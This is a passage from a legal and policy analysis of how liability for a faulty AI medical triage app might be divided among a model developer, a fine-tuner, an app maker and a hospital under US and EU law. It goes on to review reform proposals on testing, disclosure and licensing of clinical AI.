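The judge treated the app as a product "so far as plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app" (quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). The ruling did not extend to claims about ideas or expressions within the app. The man with the heart attack should therefore focus on the missing check for warning signs. If he complained only about the sentence advising him to rest, C could argue that his claim was about the app's words rather than a defect in it.

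The law professor Eric Goldman argues in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that this line is illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. The objection is strong for a triage app, whose only output is advice. But a court can still ask whether C could have added a safeguard, which is a question about the app's design even if the app produces only text.

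#### The ruling on Google as a supplier

The judge allowed the claim that Google was liable as a component manufacturer to proceed, although Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that the court relied on allegations that Google had contributed technology to the app's design and provided essential infrastructure. A resembles Google much less than a broad reading of the ruling might suggest.

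| Allegation about Google | Does it apply to A? |
|---|---|
| It initially built the model underlying the app | Yes, for the original weights |
| It contributed technology to the app's design and development | Only by publishing the weights |
| It substantially participated in integrating its models into the app | No |
| It gave the app's maker access to its cloud infrastructure | No |

Goldman worries that the ruling could make any company that offers a model for integration strictly liable for harm from other companies' products. This could happen if later courts treated supplying a model as participating in the product. The ruling does not go that far, because the court relied on a much closer relationship and, under section 5, publishing a file is not the same as helping to integrate it. A company that sends engineers to help its customers build health products has more reason to worry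 than A.

The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the app's maker. Google employees had warned years earlier that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words, and the judge found it plausible that Google knew the product was defective. This part of the ruling could matter to A if its staff knew about the chest pain fault before release and A did not disclose it. A could reply that it gave C no tailored help, whereas the court stressed that Google's cloud services catered to the app maker's specific needs.

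#### How the case ended

No jury considered these questions. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause.

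The 2025 order does not bind other judges, but it can influence them. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) presents it as evidence that courts are focusing on the design of AI systems, as they have with social media. Lawyers for A would stress that it was an early ruling by one trial court on untested allegations.

### Newer American statutes

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers all four parties in the example. They can still argue that they were not careless, that their part did not cause the injury or that somebody else was more at fault, so the law does not determine how they should divide the cost.

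The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would create federal product liability rules for AI systems. It would treat a deployer that substantially modifies a system much like a developer. If passed, the bill could settle whether AI systems are products, but courts would still have to decide which parts of a modified model were defective.

### When a warning to someone else is enough

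Model developers usually warn the companies that download their models, but never warn patients directly. American law sometimes allows this. Under the sophisticated user doctrine, a supplier does not have to warn professionals about a danger they already know or should know about. A related rule lets a supplier rely on a knowledgeable buyer to warn the people who will use the finished product, if doing so is reasonable.

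These rules help A with general risks, because C builds AI products and should know that language models make mistakes. The rules help much less if A knew about a specific hidden fault, such as a tendency to dismiss chest pain in men who also mention indigestion. C could not have known about that fault from general experience, so A would have a stronger duty to disclose it.

Makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices can rely on the learned intermediary doctrine, which lets them warn the doctor instead of the patient. The doctor is expected to weigh the risks for each patient and pass on the relevant information. C's app advises patients at home without a doctor, so the doctrine does not fit. C would have a better argument if a clinician read about the app's limits and then prescribed it to each patient, but a general invitation from D to use the app would probably not be enough.

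### Whether FDA clearance protects Company C

Federal law can block, or preempt, some state lawsuits over medical devices because it bars states from imposing a safety requirement that is "different from, or in addition to" a federal requirement for the device. The US Supreme Court has applied this rule very differently to devices that reach the market through the FDA's two main routes.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient sued over a pacemaker part that had reached the market through the 510(k) route. The court allowed her claims, largely because the FDA had reviewed whether the device was equivalent to an older one and had not set specific safety requirements for its design. The court noted that a 510(k) review took 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval.

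In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter with premarket approval ruptured in a patient's artery. The court blocked the claims because the FDA had approved that particular device after a detailed safety review, and the maker could not change its design without permission. Patients can still sue over such a device if the maker broke the FDA's own requirements and state law provides a matching claim.

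C's app would most likely reach the market through the 510(k) or De Novo route. A 510(k) clearance would not normally stop the man's lawsuit, though C could use the clearance as evidence that it had acted reasonably. Whether a De Novo classification would stop the lawsuit is less settled, because the FDA may set special requirements for the new type of device. If C sold the app without FDA review because the agency had chosen not to enforce the rules, C would have no approval to cite in its defence.

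### What disclaimers and indemnities do

The man never agreed to A's licence, so a clause in it that excludes A's liability does not bind him. In Europe, Article 15 also prevents any contract from limiting a company's liability to an injured person under the directive, including C's terms, which the man may have accepted when he opened the app.

American courts reach a similar result for most injuries from defective products. Under section 18 of the Restatement, a seller's disclaimer does not defeat an otherwise valid product liability claim for personal injury. Hospitals also have limited room to use waivers. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's highest court refused to enforce a form waiving a patient's right to sue a hospital for negligence.

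A disclaimer can still matter as evidence. If A clearly warned against medical use, the warning supports its argument that the weights were safe for their intended purpose. An app's terms can also change where a dispute is decided, since American courts often enforce clauses that send customers to private arbitration instead of a public trial.

An indemnity between companies does not reduce what the patient can claim. If A's licence had an indemnity like Google's and the man recovered €100,000 from A, C would have to repay A and cover A's legal costs, provided the clause is enforceable under national law. German law, for example, restricts unfair standard terms even between businesses. Many American courts will not make one company pay for another's negligence unless the contract says so clearly.

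The indemnity protects A only as far as C can pay. If C goes bankrupt after several injuries, A may have to pay patients itself and recover nothing. In Europe, the man can collect the full €600,000 from any liable company that has the money. In Florida, a defendant generally pays only for its own percentage of fault, so if B were responsible for a third of the harm and had no money, the man could lose $200,000.

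D should therefore ask C for proof of insurance as well as an indemnity. An indemnity from a start-up with no insurance would do little to protect a hospital from a series of claims.

### How hospitals and clinicians share the blame

Most American states treat hospitals as providers of services, so strict product liability usually does not apply to them. The man would have to show that D was negligent. For example, D might have bought the app without reading C's test report, skipped local testing or ignored complaints about missed emergencies. A breach of device rules or of D's own monitoring policy could help prove negligence.

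D's strongest defence would be that it had taken reasonable steps and could not have found the fault. But if a nurse had reviewed a sample of conversations the week before, noticed two missed heart attacks and reported them to a manager who did nothing, D would share the blame with C. Some states cap damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases, so the man might recover less from D than from C for the same injury.

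No individual clinician had a role in this case, because nobody saw the man's messages before he acted on the advice. If a nurse had used the app during a phone call, courts would ask what a reasonably careful nurse would have done with the same information. Relying on the app's advice that he could wait would be a weak defence if he had reported chest pressure and sweating. D would normally be liable for the nurse's mistake as her employer, and C could still be liable for the defective app.

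In Europe, national malpractice law governs D's care of its patients. In 2011 the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a French hospital's defective heated mattress had burned a patient during surgery. It held that the 1985 directive did not cover the hospital's liability as a service provider, so France could make public hospitals pay without proof of fault.

D, however, supplies the app for patients to use themselves, so it might count as a distributor under the new directive. A distributor is liable only if the injured person cannot identify a liable company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of a request. D can avoid this liability by keeping C's details on file.

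If D built the app itself, it would take C's place as manufacturer. European Union law counts organisations that develop products for their own use as manufacturers. Its recitals treat products made for publicly funded services as commercial, so the rules would still apply to a public hospital that offered its own app for free.

### The likely position of each party

The table assumes that D bought the finished app and that all three companies' products reached the EU market after 8 December 2026.

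| Party | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | Liable without proof of fault if its release was commercial and its weights were defective; otherwise only for fault under national law | Probably not liable if it only published a general model; more exposed if it hid a known fault or helped to build the app |
| Company B | Probably liable if its release was commercial, because it trained the model for medicine and added to the fault | Could be liable for negligence or a defective component, especially if it promoted the model for triage |
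| Company C | Liable without proof of fault for the whole loss, including defects in A's and B's models | The main defendant for negligence, defective design and failure to warn; 510(k) clearance would not normally block the claims |
| Hospital D | Usually liable only under national malpractice law; liable as a distributor if it cannot name a responsible company or its supplier | Liable for carelessness in choosing, checking or supervising the app |

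## Whether more of the duty should move to model developers

Liability law decides who pays after an injury, but not who should have to test before one. In the chest pain case, Company A's model gave the wrong advice for 10 of 100 versions of the patient's messages, Company B's fine-tuned model for 30, and Company C's finished app for 60. Device law required only Company C to test. The main reform proposals would divide the testing differently, and which part of the problem it caught would have depended on the proposal adopted.

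### Leaving the duty with the product maker

The argument for the present rule is that safety depends on how the model is used, and only C knows that. A has never seen C's prompt, which caused half of the misses. Alon Bergman, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, raised a similar objection to a White House order on voluntary federal review of the most powerful models before release. He told Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, that "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer".

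Industry groups mostly support building on existing device law. CTA, a trade group for consumer technology companies, asked the FDA to check first whether existing oversight covers generative devices, and to avoid overly restrictive new requirements. The FDA's discussion paper could add to C's work. In a passage quoted by Digital Health Insights, the agency suggests that manufacturers consider how to evaluate the device "and the underlying foundation model as applicable".

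In the example, a proper test by C would have found all 60 misses. But every other company that builds on B's model would have to find the model's weakness with chest pain on its own. And if C skips the test, no one else is required to run it.

### Baseline tests and disclosure from the developer

Suppose 200 companies build health products on A's model, and each spends $50,000 checking the model's basic medical safety. Together they spend $10 million testing the same weights. If A ran the test once and published the result, the companies could spend that money on testing their own products.

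Testing would take A very little computing power. Running 5,000 health conversations of 1,000 tokens each through an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10^16 operations, roughly one nine-millionth of what A used for training. Marking the answers takes more resources, but OpenAI already publishes results of this kind for its open models. A may worry more that a published weakness could become evidence in a lawsuit. Lawmakers could remove a related worry by stating that publishing a health test does not by itself give a model a medical purpose.

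A's test would have found 10 of the 60 misses. It could also do harm if C or Hospital D mistook "90% correct" for a result about the app. Baseline testing therefore supplements C's work but doesn't replace any of the final test.

The case for disclosure is stronger, because C can run a missing test itself but cannot reconstruct A's training data. Developers now decide how much to reveal. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. They propose that developers release more capable models openly only when credible evidence shows they can manage the risks. They focus mainly on threats such as new pathogens and automated cyberattacks, so A's small model might well pass such a review even if it fails to recognize a heart attack.

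### Walking backward from what the model can do

Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt approach the problem from the product maker's side in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*. They describe the procedure in the EU's Medical Device Regulation as "forward-walking", in which a maker defines the intended use, estimates and reduces the risks of that use, and then monitors the product. Each step depends on the one before, so a poor definition of the use undermines every later step.

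Their example is a tool that helps general practitioners decide whether to refer patients aged 40 to 85 for suspected lung cancer. The doctor uploads a chest X-ray and the patient's records, then types a request. Onitiu and colleagues identify three difficulties:

- **The request can change the use.** If a doctor asks the tool to rule out a lung abscess, it has to distinguish between lung diseases, which its maker never planned for.
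- **Reducing one risk can leave another in place.** Suppose the model invents symptoms and wrongly diagnoses empyema, a collection of pus around the lung. Training it on more cases of empyema may improve its answers about that disease without stopping the inventions. The maker also struggles to rate the risk. If it treats every invention as a worst case, the whole tool looks unreliable, but a low rating could hide serious errors.
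- **New uses appear after release.** The model may answer questions about diseases and patient groups that the maker never tested, while monitoring under the Regulation concentrates on malfunctions and serious injuries.

Part of the last point is weaker for downloaded weights. Onitiu and colleagues describe models that adapt in real time. A frozen copy adapts only within a conversation, though patients' questions can still change.

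Onitiu and colleagues propose "backward-walking" as a remedy. The maker starts with what the model can do in a broad task, such as answering questions, and works back to an intended use that the evidence supports. The maker finds out which questions the model can handle and how users need to phrase them, records the risks that remain for each task, and sets limits so that monitoring can detect systematic misuse. Onitiu and colleagues want this to complement the existing procedure, not replace it.

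C could begin by giving B's model a few thousand varied patient messages with no restrictions. It might find that the model interprets blood tests, suggests doses and reassures parents about sick babies, although C only wanted advice on urgency. C could then test or block each of these uses. This would be worthwhile, but it would probably not have helped the man with chest pain, because the app was always meant to cover heart attacks.

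Onitiu and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only the maker of the medical device. Many open models count as software of unknown provenance, so they conclude that device makers need new rules that require documentation and transparency from the companies further up the chain.

Smith and Price's published reply, *Do Specialized Medical LLMs Demand a Radically New Approach* (2025), questions how new the problem is, since doctors already use drugs and devices in ways their makers did not intend, and regulators have come to accept this. Smith and Price warn that accounting for so many possible uses before release could become "unworkable", and expect that health systems will often have to manage the final steps of putting a model into use. They also see more power over regulation as a logical result of giving makers heavier responsibilities, and ask whether makers should have that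 power. A maker would, for instance, decide which uses to explore and therefore which to test.

The comparison with drugs fits the lung cancer tool better than C's app. A doctor who prescribes a drug for an unapproved use takes professional responsibility for that decision, but a patient at home cannot judge whether a chatbot's answers fall outside its purpose. C can also block an unplanned use in software, which a drug company cannot do with a pill. The worry about power is justified, though a notified body could reduce it by testing the app with unexpected messages of its own.

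### Dividing duties by control

In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) argues that each party should answer for the choices it controls. Buytaert founded Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, and firmly supports open-weight models. He would make model developers responsible for testing and release decisions, hosting platforms for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety in the United States, where car makers certify their vehicles, drivers must pass a test, and a bar that serves a visibly drunk person can be liable for a later crash.

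Under this principle, A, B and C would each have had a reason to look for its own share of the 60 misses. But A would not know what to test just because it controls training, and Buytaert does not specify any health tests. Some faults also come from how parts combine, as when a prompt works with A's model but fails with B's. Only C has all the parts together, so it would still need a general duty to test.

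The most useful idea here for health products is how Drupal handles security faults. When someone privately reports a fault, Drupal's team prepares a fix, then publicly warns site owners to upgrade. A and B could handle dangerous medical faults the same way. They cannot recall their weights, but they can still issue warnings, which would give C the list of known faults it is expected to review under software standards. C could not upgrade as fast as a website owner because it would have to repeat much of its testing, so a warning should include a temporary measure, such as a fixed rule that C can add the same day.

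Buytaert would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. He excludes ordinary product failures, so missed heart attacks would not justify keeping A's weights off the internet.

### Regulating fine-tuners directly

B added 20 misses to the model it downloaded, and no law clearly required it to check. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines whether companies that modify other companies' models should have duties of their own. The main argument for such duties is that a modification can undo the original developer's safety work. Fine-tuning a model also typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training.

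Williams and colleagues nevertheless recommend starting with voluntary guidance, then requiring original developers to consider how others might modify their models. They would impose direct rules on fine-tuners only if modified models still caused enough harm. They warn that such rules would be hard to enforce and could drive small companies out, citing a count of more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of them apparently modified versions. They found verifiable examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is difficult to prove that a modification was the cause.

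If direct rules became necessary, Williams and colleagues suggest covering a fine-tuner only when the original model is already regulated and at least one of these conditions holds:

- the fine-tuner knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way;
- it had another reason to believe that the risk could be unacceptable, such as a warning from the original developer or a large gain in ability on tasks in a high-risk field.

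The fine-tuner would then have to register and show that the risk was acceptable.

B might escape these rules because it weakened the model by accident and never ran the comparison that would have shown this. A rule that depends on what B knew gives B a reason not to test. For health products, it would be better to base the duty on how B describes its model. The rule could require any company that offers a fine-tuned model for medical use to publish a comparison with the original. This would apply to a small fraction of the 900,000 models, and B already has both sets of weights. Some companies would drop the word "medical" to avoid the duty, but their models would then lose much of their appeal.

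Williams and colleagues concede that many duties on original developers would be impractical for open models. A cannot monitor people who fine-tune its weights on their own computers. But before release, A could fine-tune the model on an ordinary medical dataset and report whether the fine-tuned version still recognises emergencies.

### Licensing AI as physicians are licensed

Other proposals would treat clinical AI more like a new doctor than a device. Eric Bressman and colleagues explored this in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), while Congress was considering a bill to let AI prescribe medicines without human approval. According to Medical Dialogues' *From Software to Practitioner*, Bressman's group would hold the supervising clinician and institution liable for restricted or high-risk functions, and the developer liable for lower-risk functions that the AI performs with some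 autonomy.

*Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) describes a similar plan from Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard. An AI tool would take certification exams, work under expert clinicians as a resident does, and be retrained and recertified. Patel and Blumenthal suggest that either the FDA or a new national board with public and private members could certify it.

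Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published the most specific version in April 2026. Bergman told Penn LDI that the AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed the cases. The licence would cover a defined set of tasks in one setting and last a year or two. A new federal office would run the system, and developers' fees would fund it.

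The exam would add little for C's app. *SafeTune* described a fine-tuned model that kept almost all of its exam score while refusing far fewer harmful requests. An exam is better evidence about a human candidate, who has also spent years training with patients. The supervised period would be much more useful. An app that mishandles 60 of 100 descriptions of a classic heart attack would soon alarm the clinicians reviewing its cases, if enough of the patients had heart attacks. But Chevon Rariy, a member of the FDA's digital health advisory committee, told Craven that expecting overstretched clinicians to audit every output is unrealistic.

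The comparison with doctors also fails when people copy and alter a model, because a licence for A's weights would not show whether B's version was safe. Bergman's plan mostly avoids this problem by licensing a specific AI for a specific setting, which in the example means C's app at Hospital D. C would then presumably be the developer applying for the licence. Bergman also says that the institution using the AI would carry real responsibility, and he regards local validation as essential. Such licensing would add a public examiner, but C and D would still do most of the testing.

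A state version could leave patients worse off in one respect. The Cicero Institute's model bill, the *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), offers a two-year provisional licence and shields participants from liability if they substantially comply with its rules. Depending on how far the shield extends, the man with the heart attack could lose a claim while the app was least proven. Bergman advises states to leave certifying competence to the federal government.

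*Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) proposes abandoning the device framework and regulating medical AI as a drug or through a new FDA centre. It reports that 96% of AI devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, compared with roughly 79% of all devices. These figures don't measure how well makers tested their devices. Drug-style trials would produce stronger evidence about C's app, but C would probably still have to run them.

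### Free releases and small makers

The main objection to new duties on A is that it might stop releasing models for free, or exclude countries with strict rules. Buytaert warns that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy could protect them from competition without making anyone safer. He reports that more than 230 companies and organisations have signed a letter defending open weights. He also notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good but supports mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

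There is little evidence on how developers would react to a heavier duty. Meta refused to license Llama 4 to companies based in the EU, which shows that a developer can exclude a whole region, but the licence does not show why Meta did so. Google released MedGemma 2 in December 2026, even though the EU's duties for new general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. Those duties require little of most open models, so the release does not show how developers would respond to heavier ones.

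Whether A would withdraw its model probably depends most on the size of the duty. A would have little reason to withdraw it if it only had to publish one test and a description of its training data. An unlimited duty to help every company that downloads the model, or to pay for faults in their products, could well lead A to withdraw it.

Rules on developers also have limited reach. Alibaba and DeepSeek release their models from China, and C can download them as easily as A's. A regulator could instead require C to use only models with published health tests and training information. This would give developers in any country a reason to publish both if they want medical users, but C would have fewer models to choose from.

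The opposite objection is that small makers cannot afford the duties they already have. Williams and colleagues note that regulation often burdens small companies most, and that some may ignore rules they lack the resources to follow. The evidence for this objection is also indirect. None of the 16 health applications that Freyer and colleagues listed had device approval, but nobody knows how many of their makers sought approval or could have paid for it. 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight* reports that the American Hospital Association asked the FDA to address a similar lack of resources in hospitals, particularly rural ones and those that serve poorer patients.

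The objection about small makers is more serious for patients. If A stopped releasing models, C could keep its existing copy or choose another developer's model. But if C cannot pay for its tests, patients get either no app or an untested one. Most of the expensive tests concern C's app, so small makers would still need cheaper tests even if duties moved to A.

### Tests that no single party will pay for

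Once somebody publishes a test of an open model, everyone can use the result for free, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay for testing. Sharing the cost would help. Suppose C needs 3,000 emergency cases, and a clinician who costs $150 an hour takes 30 minutes to write each case and 10 minutes to judge the app's answer.

| | Writing the cases | Judging the answers | Total for each company |
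|---|---|---|---|
| C works alone | $225,000 | $75,000 | $300,000 |
| 20 companies share the cases | $11,250 | $75,000 | $86,250 |

An independent body would have to keep the shared test cases secret from the companies, run each app itself, limit the number of attempts and regularly write new cases. The FDA has asked whether third parties could do this.

Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to lead in developing test methods and risk thresholds for open models. An institute that concentrates on weapons and cyberattacks would be unfamiliar with health work, although Özcan and colleagues describe Singapore's institute as more focused on particular applications. Large hospitals could do some of this work. Pearson reports in *Call gets louder to license medical GenAI like any human healthcare professional* that Julia Hinckley of Penn LDI supports using health systems with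 AI expertise as "implementation centers".

Open weights make public testing easier, because the tester does not need A's permission. *OpenMedEval* tested 172 models this way. A public body could have run the same chest pain cases on A's and B's models and published the rise from 10 misses to 30, whether or not B cooperated. It could not test every model on Hugging Face, but it could start with those that makers name in their applications to regulators.

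| What C needs to know | Could an outside tester supply it? |
|---|---|
| How A's and B's models handle common emergencies | Yes, from the public weights |
| How C's prompts, filters and documents change the advice | Yes, if C gives access to the app |
| How the app performs for D's patients | Only with D's help |
| What text A and B used for training | No, unless A and B disclose it |
| Which faults A and B found before release | No, unless A and B disclose them |

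The case for a legal duty on A and B is strongest for the last two rows. Both companies already hold this information, and they would not have to predict how anyone will use their models. They could give sensitive details to a regulator in confidence, as the FDA's proposed master files would allow.

Public money suits tests of the weights because every company and hospital that uses the weights benefits from the tests. It would also be hard to collect a fee from A, which earns nothing from its downloads. C could pay for tests of its own app, with a lower fee for small companies. The fee should go to the regulator, which would choose the tester, because a tester that C hired directly would have a reason to please C.
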